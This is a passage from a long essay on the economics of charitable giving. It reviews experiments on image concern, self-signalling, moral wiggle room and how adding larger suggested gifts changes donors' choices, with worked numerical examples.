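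A supermarket is a good place to test avoidance because shoppers can use another door. In an experiment that Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman published in 2017, Salvation Army bell-ringers stood at one or both main entrances before Christmas. Sometimes they only rang, and sometimes they also asked people to give. Asking raised donations by 75 percent, according to Name-Correa and Yildirim. When only one entrance had a bell-ringer, asking also led many shoppers to use the other, and hardly anyone went out of their way to be asked.

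Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman offer an explanation for avoidance that doesn't involve image. A direct request arouses sympathy for those in need, which leads people to give. Someone who knows this about herself may use the other door to avoid feeling that sympathy, and she might do so even if the bell-ringer couldn't see her. Avoidance is therefore stronger evidence of shame when it disappears in private, as it did in Dana and colleagues' experiment.

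### The price of being seen

People who exit a dictator game avoid both the request and the audience. Henry and Sonntag (2019), in *Measuring image concern*, tried to price the audience separately. At a laboratory in Paris, a dictator received 100 tokens and decided how many to pay into a lottery for a recipient. Each token raised the recipient's chance of winning 50 tokens by one percentage point. A third person, the observer, would learn only whether the recipient had won.

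Before the draw, the dictator named the most he would pay to keep the observer from seeing his photograph if the recipient got nothing. The observer never saw how much he had paid into the lottery, so a generous dictator and a stingy one would look equally bad after a loss. The amount he named therefore reflects his concern for his image separately from his generosity. The observer had no money at stake, so the dictator also wasn't paying to avoid disappointing her.

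About a third of the dictators would pay nothing, and another third would pay large amounts. Those who paid more for anonymity also put more into the lottery, presumably to reduce the risk of being seen after a loss. In a later game where pairs repeatedly chose to cooperate or cheat, those who had paid more cooperated less than others when nobody was watching, and moved further towards what observers approved of when somebody was.

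A model in which everyone values image equally will overstate the pressure on a third of the population and understate it for another third. Differences in how much people value image may also help explain why so many of Dana and colleagues' dictators stayed in the game.

Henry and Sonntag measured only what people would pay to hide a bad result, because they worried that anyone who paid to display a good one would look like a show-off. A 2022 study by Butera, Metcalfe, Morrison and Taubinsky measured what people would pay to do either. In one of its experiments, members of a YMCA in North Carolina joined a programme in which each visit to the gym raised money for a good cause. Before it started, the researchers asked members what they would pay to have their attendance announced to the other participants, or to keep it from being announced. Members answered separately for each possible level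 of attendance.

This method puts a price on recognition at each level of attendance. People would typically pay to be recognised for going often and to avoid being recognised for going rarely. At the YMCA, the value of recognition rose fastest at the bottom of the scale and flattened towards the top, so an extra visit improved the image of someone who rarely went more than that of a regular. If charitable gifts work the same way, this pattern does not fit the choice reversal, which requires a small gift to relieve less shame when the donor is far below the standard. But the YMCA experiment varied attendance within a fixed range, while the reversal depends on what happens when the range itself expands.

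### Who gains from social pressure

The argument that pressure harms people is that they give up money, or go out, to avoid a request they could simply have refused. Ridout counters that a good image is itself worth having. On this view, a man who gives $10 to look generous has bought something he wants, so we shouldn't count the whole gift as a loss to him just because he doesn't care about the charity.

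Whether an ordinary person gains depends on what we compare his position with. In the earlier signalling example, where half the population was generous, he gave 20 for an image worth 30, which left him 10 better off than if he had refused.

If the charity had never asked, though, observers would have had no new evidence and would still have put the chance that he was generous at one half. He would have had the same image, worth 30, without giving. Compared with never being asked, he therefore loses 20 by giving to keep a reputation he already had.

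In a signalling model, a request that improves some people's reputations harms other people's, and the gains and losses cancel out if everyone values image equally. If people mind a bad reputation more than they enjoy a good one, as the YMCA results suggest, the losses are larger. Ridout's point therefore holds for donors whose reputations improve, but image can't benefit everyone at once.

It also doesn't overturn the estimates from Chicago. DellaVigna and colleagues allowed the satisfaction of giving to include prestige, so in their model image could help people as well as hurt them. If most people had expected the gain in standing to outweigh the drawbacks of the visit, the flyer should have made them more likely to answer the door.

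When one person is pressed to give, others who value the charity also benefit. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, each donor would like the charity to have more money but hopes that others will provide it, so without pressure it raises too little. Suppose each of 100 neighbours loses $2 by giving $10 under pressure, but values every dollar the others give at 3 cents. The other 99 give $990, which is worth $29.70 to each neighbour. Each would avoid her own visit if she could, but would still vote for the campaign. With enough pressure, though, people can end up giving more than the cause is worth to them. Name-Correa and Yildirim conclude that regulation of fundraising should be light, and note that the United States exempts charities from its Do Not Call list.

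This argument is weaker for the Chicago appeals. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that three-quarters of the people solicitors approached had no altruism towards the charity, so they would get little from their neighbours' gifts. The hospital's appeal raised only 24 cents per household after expenses, against a loss to households of $1.10. The hospital would have to do about $4.60 worth of good with each dollar to make up for that loss. The research centre's appeal raised nothing after expenses, so it had no benefits to offset the harm.

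DellaVigna and colleagues favour letting people opt out, which spares the reluctant and still lets willing donors give. They suggest that charities might raise more this way, because willing donors give larger amounts and would make sure to be at home. Their results for the tick-box don't support this. It reduced the average amount raised by about 30 cents per household, though that estimate is imprecise, and large gifts did not increase. A charity that offers the box may spare households a good deal of discomfort, but it will probably raise less money.

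## What happens when a larger gift is added to the options

If a charity adds $100 to a letter suggesting $10, reluctant donors may give nothing, as in the graduate's case. But the larger amount could also make $10 look modest, so that people who would have refused give $10. Refusals can increase in models based on signalling, shame that levels off, or a bonus for meeting an aspiration. Small gifts increase in models where shame grows ever faster, and in Hashidate and Yoshihara's model, where people choose partly at random.

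If people can only refuse, make the small gift or make the large one, adding the large gift has these effects:

| Behaviour | Share who refuse | Share who make the small gift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has a fixed ranking | same or lower | same or lower |
| Choice reversal | higher | lower |
| Move towards the middle | lower | higher |

Before the charity adds the large gift, everyone is in one of these two groups, so at most one group's share can rise after the addition. A rise in either share would violate Regularity, because adding an option would have made an existing one more likely to be chosen. The important question is therefore which share rose.

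### Whether people give, and how much

Ridout's version of Berger and Smith's 1997 findings describes one donor and two menus. It includes no response rates or gift sizes, so it doesn't show how many donors behave like the graduate.

In *The impact of direct marketing appeals on charitable marketing effectiveness* (1996), Smith and Berger tested several features of charity appeals on 18,144 potential donors. They used a factorial design, varying the features in combination so that they could estimate the effect of each from a single mailing. Suggested amounts and the framing of the appeal affected how many people gave, but not how much. Using statistics rather than a story affected the size of gifts, but not the number of donors.

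The reversal requires an effect on the number of donors, since the graduate changes her mind about whether to give. But a low suggestion could also produce such an effect by encouraging people to give, even if a high one puts no one off.

Researchers have to separate whether people give from how much they give, because the average gift can mislead. Suppose 40 people send $50 and 60 people send $10, for an average of $26. If a new letter leads 30 of the small donors to give nothing and changes nothing else, the average rises to about $33, although nobody has given more and the charity has lost $300.

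Desmet and Feinberg (2003), in *Ask and ye shall receive*, conclude from earlier research that asking for more generally raises the average gift and lowers the number of donors, though not in every study. This pattern resembles the reversal, but whether it is the same effect depends on what the researchers did with the small amounts.

In 1987, Weyant and Smith sent some people letters suggesting gifts of $5, $10 or $25, and others letters suggesting $50, $100 or $250. More people gave when the suggested amounts were lower. Someone with a fixed ranking could have behaved this way if she treated the suggested amounts as her only options for giving, and preferred giving $10 to giving nothing but giving nothing to giving $50. To test whether adding a larger gift reverses people's preferences, the researchers would have had to keep the small amounts on the list and add $250.

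Warwick (1999), in *How Big a Gift Should You Ask For?*, describes a much larger test with the same limitation. Three groups of 22,653 households received letters that differed only in the minimum gift they suggested. Raising the minimum both removes a small option and makes the request more demanding, so if refusals rose, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

A 1988 study by Fraser, Hite and Sauer comes closer to testing this, because it changed the extremes of the list. According to Desmet and Feinberg's review, the study found that larger average gifts did not systematically go with fewer donors. This is some evidence that a large amount at the top of a list doesn't usually drive people away. The review offers only limited support for the idea that people move towards the middle. Many donors followed the suggested amounts, but the middle one was not the most popular. A larger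 amount could still have made the middle one more popular than it would otherwise have been.

Some evidence on how much people give is also less relevant to the reversal than it looks. When people phoned a radio station to donate, Shang and Croson told them about another donor's gift. Mentioning a large gift raised donations by about 12 percent in the most successful version. But these callers had already decided to give, so the experiment could hardly detect people who would have stayed away after hearing about a large gift.

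### Why a suggestion is not a menu

A fundraising letter usually doesn't list all of a donor's options, because donors can send amounts other than those suggested. A graduate whose letter suggests only $10 or only $100 can still send either amount.

Taken literally, the short and long letters offer the same menu, so a theory in which only the menu matters can't explain why anyone would answer them differently. The best option under a norm that favours generosity is also the same in both cases, and it may be to give away everything the graduate owns. Models of shame apply to such letters only if people treat the suggested amounts as their real options or as information about what is expected.

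Desmet and Feinberg consider someone who is thinking of giving about $42. She might give $50 if the suggested amounts are $10, $25, $50 and $100, but $40 if they go up in tens. If every suggestion is above $100, she might refuse, or ignore the list and give something close to $42. In their field trial with a French charity, the suggested amounts accounted for as much as 12 percent of donation behaviour, and people's preference for round sums accounted for 7 percent. The suggestions could pull gifts towards them even when they had no obvious effect on the average gift or the number of donors.

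They also cite a finding that requests people consider unrealistic have little influence. This fits signalling better than the shame model, because a gift nobody makes changes nothing under signalling, while any available option can raise the standard under the shame model. A defender of the shame model could reply that donors don't see an unrealistic request as a real option.

Edwards and List (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of why Suggestions Work in Charitable Fundraising*, isolated the effect of a suggestion by comparing it with no suggestion. In September 2009, paid students phoned recent graduates of the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point to ask for donations. The researchers divided 9,487 graduates at random into four groups of roughly equal size. Callers named no amount to one group and suggested $20 to another:

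| | No amount | $20 suggested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed to give, out of everyone in the group | 3.01% | 4.47% |
| Agreed to give, out of those who heard the full request | 9.55% | 12.6% |
| Average pledge | $23.92 | $19.35 |
| Pledged per person in the group | $0.72 | $0.86 |

The suggestion increased the number of donors by nearly half. The average fell partly because new donors gave small amounts, but the share of all graduates who pledged more than $20 also fell, so some people who would have pledged more apparently pledged $20 instead. The increase in donors and the smaller pledges largely cancelled out, and the difference in the total could be due to chance.

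Edwards and List propose several ways a suggestion could change the appeal of each gift. The results fit better with the idea that people fear giving an embarrassingly small amount but don't know what counts as small. Once the caller mentions $20, people know $20 is enough. Someone who would have given $30 to be safe can give less, and someone who would have refused because she could spare only $20 can now give it. The results fit less well with the idea that a suggestion makes larger gifts look especially generous and smaller ones look stingy, because then more people should have pledged over $20, and fewer did.

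The same fear could produce the reversal. A graduate who thought $10 was a decent gift may stop thinking so when she sees $100 next to it. But the phone experiment can't confirm this, because the suggested amount was lower than the average unprompted pledge.

Callers suggested slightly odd amounts, such as $20.03, to the other two groups. In one group, they explained that the amount matched the person's year of graduation, and about as many people pledged as when the suggestion was $20. In the other, they gave no explanation, and about 3.5 percent pledged. The evidence that these two groups differed is weak. If the difference is real, the few cents are very unlikely to have caused it, and how people understood the request must have mattered.

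Edwards and List also mention experiments in which fundraisers told people that "every penny helps", which raised the number of donors by around 20 percent. The phrase doesn't add an option, since people could always give a penny, but it makes a small gift easier to defend. Adding it to the long letter would be a simple way to test why people refuse. If they refuse because $100 has made $10 look stingy, many of them should give once the phrase is added.

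### What two groups of letters can show

Charities usually test their letters by sending different versions to different people. Suppose, as before, that 40 percent refuse the short letter and 50 percent of a comparable group refuse the long one. If each person's response to each letter is fixed, and the groups are large enough to ignore chance differences, then at least 10 percent of people would give after reading the short letter but refuse after reading the long one.

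The true figure could be as high as 50 percent, if everyone who refused the short letter would have given in response to the long one. Some people might think $10 is too little to bother with but gladly send $100. Many people could also reverse even if the two letters had equal refusal rates. Each person gets only one letter, so the experiment can't identify anyone who would reverse.

Such tests also have to be large, because few people answer charity letters. If 3 percent would normally give, a charity needs about 17,000 letters of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 2.5 percent. Warwick's groups were big enough. Edwards and List note that Weyant and Smith got too few responses to tell whether either of their lists did better than a letter with no suggestions.

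Sending both letters to the same graduate would show whether she switches from giving to refusing, if she didn't feel bound to be consistent. But people don't always respond to the same letter in the same way, so a graduate who gives one week and refuses the next may have reacted to the extra option or may have been in a different mood. To tell which, researchers need to know how likely she is to refuse each letter.

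### How a generous option can favour the middle

Hashidate and Yoshihara model those probabilities directly. A person in their model cares only about her own money, but dislikes committing herself to one option when there is a norm to live up to. She chooses a probability p for each option so as to maximise the sum, over all the options, of

u(x)p(x) − c(p(x), T).

Here u(x) is how much she values the money she keeps, and c is the cost of committing. The normative ceiling, T, is the norm score of the best option on the menu. Dillenberger and Sadowski's model uses the same standard, but a person in that model would pay to avoid a demanding menu. Here she instead changes how likely she is to choose each option on it.

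In their worked example, u is the money she keeps in dollars, T is the most the recipient could get, and the cost is

γ[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], with γ = e^(T/5).

This is zero if p is 0 or 1 and lowest if p is one half, so she is rewarded for leaving things open. The reward is larger when the menu contains a more generous option. For each option, the best probability satisfies

p/(1 − p) = e^((m − λ)/γ),

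where m is the money she keeps and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When γ is large, differences in money hardly affect her odds.

If she can only keep $10 or split it equally, the most the recipient can get is $5, so γ is about 2.72. If she can also give everything away, γ rises to 7.39. The probabilities for each menu are:

| Menu | Keep $10 | Split equally | Give $10 |
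| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep or split | 0.715 | 0.285 | – |
| Keep or give everything | 0.663 | – | 0.337 |
| Split or give everything | – | 0.584 | 0.416 |
| All three | 0.483 | 0.322 | 0.195 |

Adding the option to give everything changes the probabilities in the first menu in two ways. If γ had stayed at 2.72, the new option would have slightly reduced the probabilities of both existing options, to 0.688 for keeping and 0.259 for splitting. The rise in γ also flattens the probabilities, making the most likely option much less likely and the others more likely. The equal split gains more from this flattening than it loses to the new option, so its probability rises overall. In this case, an existing option becomes more likely only if its original probability was below about 0.345.

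When the equal split is added to the second menu, or the option of keeping everything is added to the third, the most generous option was already on the menu, so the standard doesn't change. As a result, there is no extra flattening, and both old options are chosen less often.

Hashidate and Yoshihara prove that this holds generally. An old option can gain only if the new one raises the standard, and any gains go to the more generous of the old options. The old option that leaves the person with the most money never gains.

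In the model, adding a large gift to a charity appeal can't make anyone more likely to refuse, so it can't make refusal more common in any group, however varied. The test with two groups is therefore more useful here than it first appears. If people had only the listed options, and significantly more of them refused when the large gift was available, the model would be wrong about at least some of them.

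A single switch by one person would not refute it. Someone with the probabilities in the table has a 0.285 chance of splitting the money when she can only keep or split it, and a 0.483 chance of keeping everything when all three options are available. If the choices are independent, about 14 percent of such people would split the money in the first case and keep everything in the second. They would seem to have reversed, even though the extra option makes each of them less likely to keep everything.

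Hashidate and Yoshihara predict that adding a conspicuously large amount to a charity's donation page will move people from the smallest gift to the middle one, even if almost nobody chooses the large amount. Adding an amount below the current maximum should have no such effect.

The worked example is a poor guide to this prediction, because the person gives everything away almost a fifth of the time. Under the same formula, she would agree to a request to give $20 even more often, about 29 percent of the time, though it would leave her $10 out of pocket. The theory doesn't require γ to grow so fast. If γ rose only to 5 and the new option were to give $30, she would choose it less than 1 percent of the time, and the probability of an equal split would still rise from 0.285 to about 0.38. Adding a large gift that few people choose can therefore make people choose the middle one more often,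 as long as it doesn't make them almost indifferent to money.

### Which option gained

The example uses the menus from Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu's experiment, in which 42 percent of the dictators violated Regularity. The dictators set probabilities instead of picking one division, so the researchers can see each person's probabilities on every menu. This solves the problem with the letters.

A dictator could violate Regularity in six ways, because any of the three options can be the one added, and either of the two old options can then become more likely to be chosen. Only one of these matches the graduate's reversal, in which the dictator becomes more likely to keep everything once they can give everything away as well as keep it or split it equally. If the equal split becomes more likely instead, the dictator has moved towards the middle.

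The overall figure of 42 percent doesn't distinguish between them, and Hashidate and Yoshihara don't report which options gained. They do point out that the existing data could settle the matter. Their model allows only one violation for each view of what is right:

| Best option by the person's norm | Option whose addition can cause a violation | Old option that can gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give everything | Give everything | Split equally |
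| Split equally | Split equally | Give everything |
| Keep everything | Keep everything | Give everything |

The second row shows that the prediction about donation pages doesn't apply to everyone. Someone who thinks an equal split is fairest doesn't see giving everything as a higher standard, so adding that option should not push her towards the middle. A large suggested amount probably helps charities more if donors think giving more is always better.

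The model only partly fits other features of the experiment. It assumes that people give every option some chance, but 17 percent of the dictators chose a single option with certainty on all four menus. When all three divisions were available, 44 percent gave each of them some chance. Hashidate and Yoshihara take this as support for their assumption, but more than half of the dictators ruled out at least one option.

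The model also implies that the most selfish option is always the most likely to be chosen. This held when dictators chose between giving everything away and one other option, but they were more evenly divided between keeping everything and splitting equally. Unfortunately, researchers looking for the reversal have to add a more generous option to this second menu.

### When keeping everything could gain

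The assumption that people care only about their own money also rules out the reversal. Flattening moves probability from the most likely option to the others, whatever those options are. Suppose a warm glow makes an equal split worth 10 to someone, keeping everything worth 5, and giving everything away worth 0. With the same γ as before, she splits equally with probability 0.715 if her only other option is to keep everything. If she can also give everything away, this probability falls to 0.483, and the probability that she keeps everything rises from 0.285 to 0.322.

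So the same mechanism can make a person who likes to share behave a little more like the graduate. Hashidate and Yoshihara exclude such people because their method of inferring a person's norm relies on knowing that she prefers more money. But the informal explanation of the reversal concerns a donor who doesn't want to give at all, and for that donor the two accounts make opposite predictions.

Wanting to be fair on average could also make selfish choices more common. Hashidate and Yoshihara give the example of someone who likes money but also wants her average share to be close to $5. If she can only keep everything or split it, she has to split it often, and she keeps everything with probability 0.175. If she can also give everything away, she can balance selfish outcomes with generous ones, and the probability that she keeps everything rises to 0.399.

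She also gives everything away with probability 0.270, which someone who found the large gift too expensive would be unlikely to do. Her apparent reversal therefore seems to differ from the graduate's. To detect the graduate's motive, researchers would have to look for people who became more likely to keep everything and almost never gave everything away.

Even a move towards the equal split would not prove that the standard had changed. Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu suggest that dictators may be more willing to leave the outcome to chance when the worst they can get is $5 than when it is zero. Adding the option to give everything away makes the worst outcome zero, which could itself change the probabilities they choose.

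Hashidate and Yoshihara propose a test that would separate the two explanations. The dictator first chooses between two options: $5 for herself and nothing for the recipient, or $8 for herself and $2 for the recipient. The researchers then add a third option, $5 for herself and $10 for the recipient. Her worst outcome is still $5, but the most generous option now gives the recipient more. Only a change in the standard could then make her more likely to choose one of the old options. The test is strange, however, because the old option that could become more likely is $5 and nothing, which leaves both people worse off than $8 and $2.

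Experiments in which people can take money as well as give it are a more serious problem for the model. In Ferguson and Flynn's small experiment, giving nothing became more common when people could also take. The model rules this out, whatever people's norms are, because giving nothing was the most selfish of the old options.

The effect of an added option may depend on how the recipient came to need the dictator's generosity. Abraham and Krcal (2026) varied whether dictators could take money and whether recipients could opt out of the game. The option to take money affected dictators' choices when recipients could not opt out, as in earlier experiments, but it mattered less when recipients had entered voluntarily. The researchers ruled out reciprocity as the explanation. Dictators may instead feel less responsible for someone who chose to take part.

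## Whether the observer is another person or oneself

If a larger suggested gift makes some graduates refuse a letter, concern for other people's opinions doesn't easily explain it. The shame model requires an observer who knows what the graduate could have given, but she throws the letter away at home, and the university can't tell whether she opened it. In a signalling model, a refusal that could be an oversight carries little stigma.

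Social image could still make silence better than a small gift, because the university sees the gifts that arrive. If she answers a suggestion of $100 with $10, the fundraising office knows that she read the letter and chose the small amount, whereas it learns almost nothing from silence. But the only observer is a clerk she will never meet, and few people would pay $10 to look good to that clerk.

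The graduate knows exactly what she did, so if her opinion of herself matters enough to her, she could reverse her choice even if no one else saw it. The bonus and justification models don't need an outside observer either, so evidence that people behave the same way in private would not by itself favour self-image over those models.

### A later self as the audience

Self-signalling means choosing an act partly because it will be evidence to oneself of what sort of person one is. The mathematics is the same as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, except that the giver herself later estimates how generous she is. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) explain in *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of this literature, that she must have forgotten some of her motives by then. If she remembered them perfectly, she would learn nothing from the gift, so her self-image would give her no reason to make it.

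The earlier example with two types of people also works for one person at two dates. Suppose a graduate is not generous, but will later think it equally likely that she is or isn't. Being certain that she was generous would be worth $60 to her. A generous person would always make the largest gift suggested, which in the short letter is $20. If she would give whether or not she was generous, remembering the gift leaves her chance of being generous at one half, which is worth $30, while remembering a refusal is worth nothing. The gift only helps if she forgets why she made it, so she is sure to give only if the chance of forgetting is above two-thirds. If the letter also suggests $100, a generous person would give that, so remembering a gift of $20 would show her that she wasn't generous. She therefore gives nothing, and the reversal occurs even though no one else is observing her.

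This requires an oddly selective memory, in which she forgets her motive but remembers the gift, the $100 she passed over, and any refusal. If she will remember only that she sent $20, she has no reason to stop giving when she gets the longer letter. If she will soon forget that the letter ever came, throwing it away does almost no harm to her self-image, so she doesn't need to send the $20 in the first place.

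People seem to remember themselves as more generous than they were. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Carlson and colleagues in which dictators later recalled giving more than they had, though not when a computer had made the choices. This is evidence that people care about their self-image, but misremembering also weakens the motive to give, because someone who will remember being generous anyway can keep her money.

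Van der Weele and von Siemens tested the role of memory more directly. Participants decided on a donation and then received a bracelet. Some would earn a bonus two weeks later only if they came back with the bracelet intact, while others only had to come back. If people expected the bracelet to remind them of their decision, those who had to keep it intact should have behaved less selfishly, but the requirement made no significant difference.

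### What a test has to rule out

An experimenter can remove all other observers but not the person choosing, so there is no condition without self-observation to use as a comparison. Critics also point out that a bad feeling in private need not be about oneself. Fehr and Charness argue that someone who gives nothing to a beggar may feel bad out of pity for the beggar, as she would on seeing a starving child on television. Private guilt and a personal rule about giving would have similar effects.

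To isolate self-image, researchers need to change what an act reveals about a person without changing what it does for anyone else. Mechtenberg and colleagues did this in a study, described by Bénabou and Henkel, before a ballot on banning the dehorning of cattle. They told half of their subjects that people who harm animals also tend to harm humans, and the other half that empathy with animals and empathy with humans are unrelated. This information changed what a vote implied about the voter, but not what the ban would do for cattle. Subjects in the first group were more likely to support the ban.

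Another method is a placebo task, which is identical except that the choice reveals nothing about the trait in question. Researchers can also look for asymmetries, since people protecting their self-image should avoid or forget bad news about themselves but not good news. Some experiments make people more aware of themselves. Falk had participants choose between taking money and sparing another person a painful electric shock, and fewer took the money when they could see themselves in a mirror or on live video.

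Bénabou and Henkel discuss two main threats to such studies. The first is confusion, which is common even in simple experiments. Koppel and colleagues found that 22 percent of subjects misunderstood important aspects of the dictator game. A placebo task helps because confused people should behave the same way in it as in the real task. The second is that participants may want to please the experimenter, in which case what looks like concern for self-image is really concern for social image. Double-blind procedures, in which not even the experimenter can link a choice to a person, reduce this danger. They don't remove guilt or personal rules, so privacy alone can't establish that people are motivated by self-image.

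### Choosing not to know

The best-known evidence for self-image comes from an experiment in which dictators could avoid learning how their choice would affect the recipient. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), had dictators choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators knew these payoffs, 74 percent chose B.

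Other dictators knew only their own payments, $6 for A and $5 for B. The recipient's payments were equally likely to be the ones above, which put the two players' interests in conflict, or the reverse, which made A better for both. Dictators could click a button to find out which for free, but only 56 percent did. When interests conflicted, 37.5 percent chose B, about half the share among dictators who were automatically shown the recipient's payments.

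Altruism can't explain this, because anyone willing to give up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more should click. Self-image can explain it if people think less badly of themselves for choosing selfishly in ignorance than for doing so knowingly. Without looking, a dictator expects either option to give the recipient $3 on average, so she can take A without seeming to deprive anyone.

Suppose that knowingly taking A when interests conflict costs a dictator 50 cents' worth of self-image, and that taking it in ignorance costs her nothing. Her behaviour then depends on what the recipient's extra $4 is worth to her:

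| Value of the recipient's extra $4 | If she knows that interests conflict | If she can choose whether to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | takes A | doesn't look, takes A |
| 60 cents | takes B | doesn't look, takes A |
| $1.20 | takes B | looks, and takes B if interests conflict |

The person in the middle row gives because she would otherwise think badly of herself. If she looked, she would have an even chance of discovering a conflict, in which case she would pay $1 for 60 cents' worth of satisfaction. Not looking saves her 20 cents on average.

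She might also think less of herself for not looking, since a truly generous person would have looked. Grossman and van der Weele (2017) show that ignorance can still be worthwhile if it hurts her self-image less than knowingly behaving selfishly would. In the example, it is worthwhile as long as the loss to her self-image is worth no more than 20 cents to her. In their experiments, many people who didn't look before deciding were willing to look afterwards, so laziness is not the whole explanation. Some people paid to remain ignorant.

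The original experiment was small, with 32 dictators choosing whether to look and 19 in the version with full information, but later studies have confirmed the basic finding. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) ran a double-blind experiment in which 53 percent of dictators avoided the information. In a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, covering 6,531 participants in 22 studies, 40 percent avoided it. Generosity fell less than in the original experiment, from 57 percent choosing the generous option under full information to 41 percent when they could avoid the information.

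How much of this avoidance comes from self-image is less clear. Exley and Kessler ran a placebo version with roughly 6,400 people across six studies. The payment that would have gone to the chooser went to a third participant, so not looking could no longer excuse selfishness. Many people still didn't look. According to the two reviews, worry about seeming selfish to oneself explains at most 34 percent of the avoidance, and less than 20 percent in some of the studies. The rest seems to come from inattention, confusion, a reluctance to trade one person's payment against another's, and a dislike of bad news. But the placebo removes only the worry about selfishness, and some people may also have wanted to avoid seeing themselves as having knowingly shortchanged a stranger.

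The reviewers also disagree about an experiment in which Grossman changed the default. About 45 percent of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the recipient's payments, compared with 25 percent when they had to click one button or the other and 3 percent when they had to click to avoid learning. Because such small changes can nearly eliminate ignorance, Fehr and Charness conclude that self-image is a fragile cause of it. Bénabou and Henkel reply that self-image predicts the drop, because it is harder to think well of oneself after actively refusing to look. Both views are reasonable, but if self-image can explain a small effect of the default as easily as a large one, the experiment doesn't test that explanation very well. Either way, a charity can expect people to find it harder to ignore what a gift would do if they have to say that they don't want to know.

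### When the choice may not count

A more demanding test varies the probability that a decision takes effect. Lowering that probability makes the decision cost less on average, but the person who made it still knows what she chose. Grossman's *Self-Signaling Versus Social-Signaling in Giving* (2015) used this idea to separate the two audiences, other people and oneself. In the experiment, dictators' choices took effect either for certain or with a probability of one-third, and Grossman also varied what an observer could learn.

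Suppose a gift costs each of two dictators $3 more than the satisfaction of giving is worth to her. If an observer is sure to see the choice, the improvement in her image is worth $2 to the first dictator and $4 to the second. The table shows each dictator's net gain from choosing to give when the choice is certain to count and when it counts a third of the time. The last row assumes that an outcome is half as convincing when chance might have produced it.

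| What the observer learns | Image worth $2 | Image worth $4 | Effect on giving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dictator's choice | −$1, then +$1 | +$1, then +$3 | rises |
| The outcome, and whether the dictator decided it | −$1, then −33 cents | +$1, then +33 cents | none |
| Only the outcome | −$1, then −67 cents | +$1, then −33 cents | falls |

Someone who is signalling to herself always knows her own choice, so the first row always applies to her, whatever anybody else can see. She should therefore give more when the choice is less likely to count. Someone who cares about an outside observer should give more, the same or less, depending on what that observer learns.

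Grossman found little evidence of self-signalling and stronger evidence of social signalling, particularly after excluding people who were probably selfish. Generous choices became slightly more common when they were less likely to count, but the difference could have been due to chance. The bonus model also predicts more giving when the choice is less likely to count, so this result is a problem for it too.

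One null result can't rule out self-signalling, especially if its effects are small, and some evidence from hypothetical choices suggests that it does occur. Bénabou and Henkel cite a study by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which people said they would pay more to protect endangered animals than they did pay when the money was real. There was no such gap for a restaurant voucher. People could have overstated what they would give in order to feel virtuous, since the money was imaginary, but they could equally have done so to impress the researcher.

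### When someone can see what you look at

If people avoid information to protect their image, they might look at even less of it when someone can see what they look at. Wang and Camerer tested this with 128 participants in *Allocators are more prosocial when affected agents can visually eavesdrop* (2024). Each participant chose between ways of dividing money and had to click on boxes on a screen to see the payments. In one condition nobody watched. In the other, a person whose payment depended on the decision could see every click through screen-sharing, but not the final choice.

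Participants chose the option that paid them the most 74.2 percent of the time when nobody was watching and 62.0 percent when someone was. In the two-person games, they also spent relatively longer looking at the other person's payments when someone was watching. Even in private, they rarely avoided looking at those payments, perhaps because they had to open boxes to see their own, so looking at the other person's took no special decision.

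The change in choices is harder to explain than the change in attention. Since the observer never saw the choice, a selfish person could have made a good impression by looking carefully and then taking the money. Wang and Camerer suggest that people who look at the observer's payment raise her hopes and then feel guilty about disappointing her. This explanation, called guilt aversion, requires another person but not a judgment about character.

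Participants took turns at choosing and watching, and the order seems to have mattered. Before they had watched anyone, 73.1 percent of their choices were selfish when they were watched and 75.8 percent when they made the same decisions unwatched, a difference that could be due to chance. After a block of trials spent watching others, the rates were 51.1 percent when watched and 72.5 percent when unwatched. Participants may not have realised how much their clicks revealed until they had seen someone else's. They may also have been copying what they saw, or thinking more about how it feels to depend on a stranger's decision. The overall gap is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of being watched than it first seems.

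### Private gifts outside the laboratory

*Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior* (Dubé, Luo and Fang, 2015) provides probably the best field evidence for self-signalling. Customers of a Chinese mobile phone company received text messages offering cinema tickets with a discount, a donation to charity for each ticket sold, or both. Discounts and donations each increased sales on their own. But when a discount was combined with a donation that was at least moderately large, sales rose with small discounts and then fell as the discounts got bigger.

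A discount makes the purchase weaker evidence of generosity, as payment does for volunteering in Bénabou and Tirole's model. This could explain why sales fell, even though a lower price should never put off an ordinary buyer. Customers were also less likely to report feeling good about themselves when a large discount came with a large donation. They bought the tickets privately by phone, so they had little reason to worry about what others would conclude. Sympathy for the charity can't explain the fall in sales, because the discount didn't reduce the donation.

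An audience can also weaken this private evidence. *Unobserved altruism* reports experiments in which public recognition made people less likely to make modest donations, and attributes this to self-signalling, because a donor who gives in public can't be sure whether she did it out of kindness or for the applause. So publicity doesn't always increase giving, although it did when people had to write their contributions on a blackboard.

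Adena and Huck's experiment with an opera house is closer to the fundraising letter. Customers booking tickets online saw a request to help disadvantaged schoolchildren. Some could ignore it, while others who didn't want to donate had to tick a box that said either "No, thank you" or that they had already given. Donations were lower when customers could ignore the request. Bénabou and Henkel attribute this entirely to self-image, reasoning that the opera house saw who donated in both cases. But a ticked box also shows the opera house that the customer noticed the request, which it can't tell when the customer doesn't respond, so the difference could come from wanting to look generous either to oneself or to the opera house.

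### Which audience each finding needs

Self-image can't easily explain why the dictators studied by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) hardly ever paid to leave the game unless the recipient would otherwise hear of it, because they knew in either case that they could have shared. Other findings are easier to reconcile with self-image, or with both audiences:

| Finding | Audience | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
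| Dictators give exactly the $1 that chance might have imposed | other people | the amount can mislead the recipient, but not the dictator |
| Dictators avoid information in double-blind sessions | no outside audience | nobody can link the choice to them |
| Students use small risks as excuses for keeping money | no outside audience | their choices are anonymous |
| Large discounts reduce sales of tickets with a donation | no outside audience | the purchase is private |
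| Householders tick a box to avoid a fundraiser | either | they avoid both the fundraiser and a test of their own generosity |
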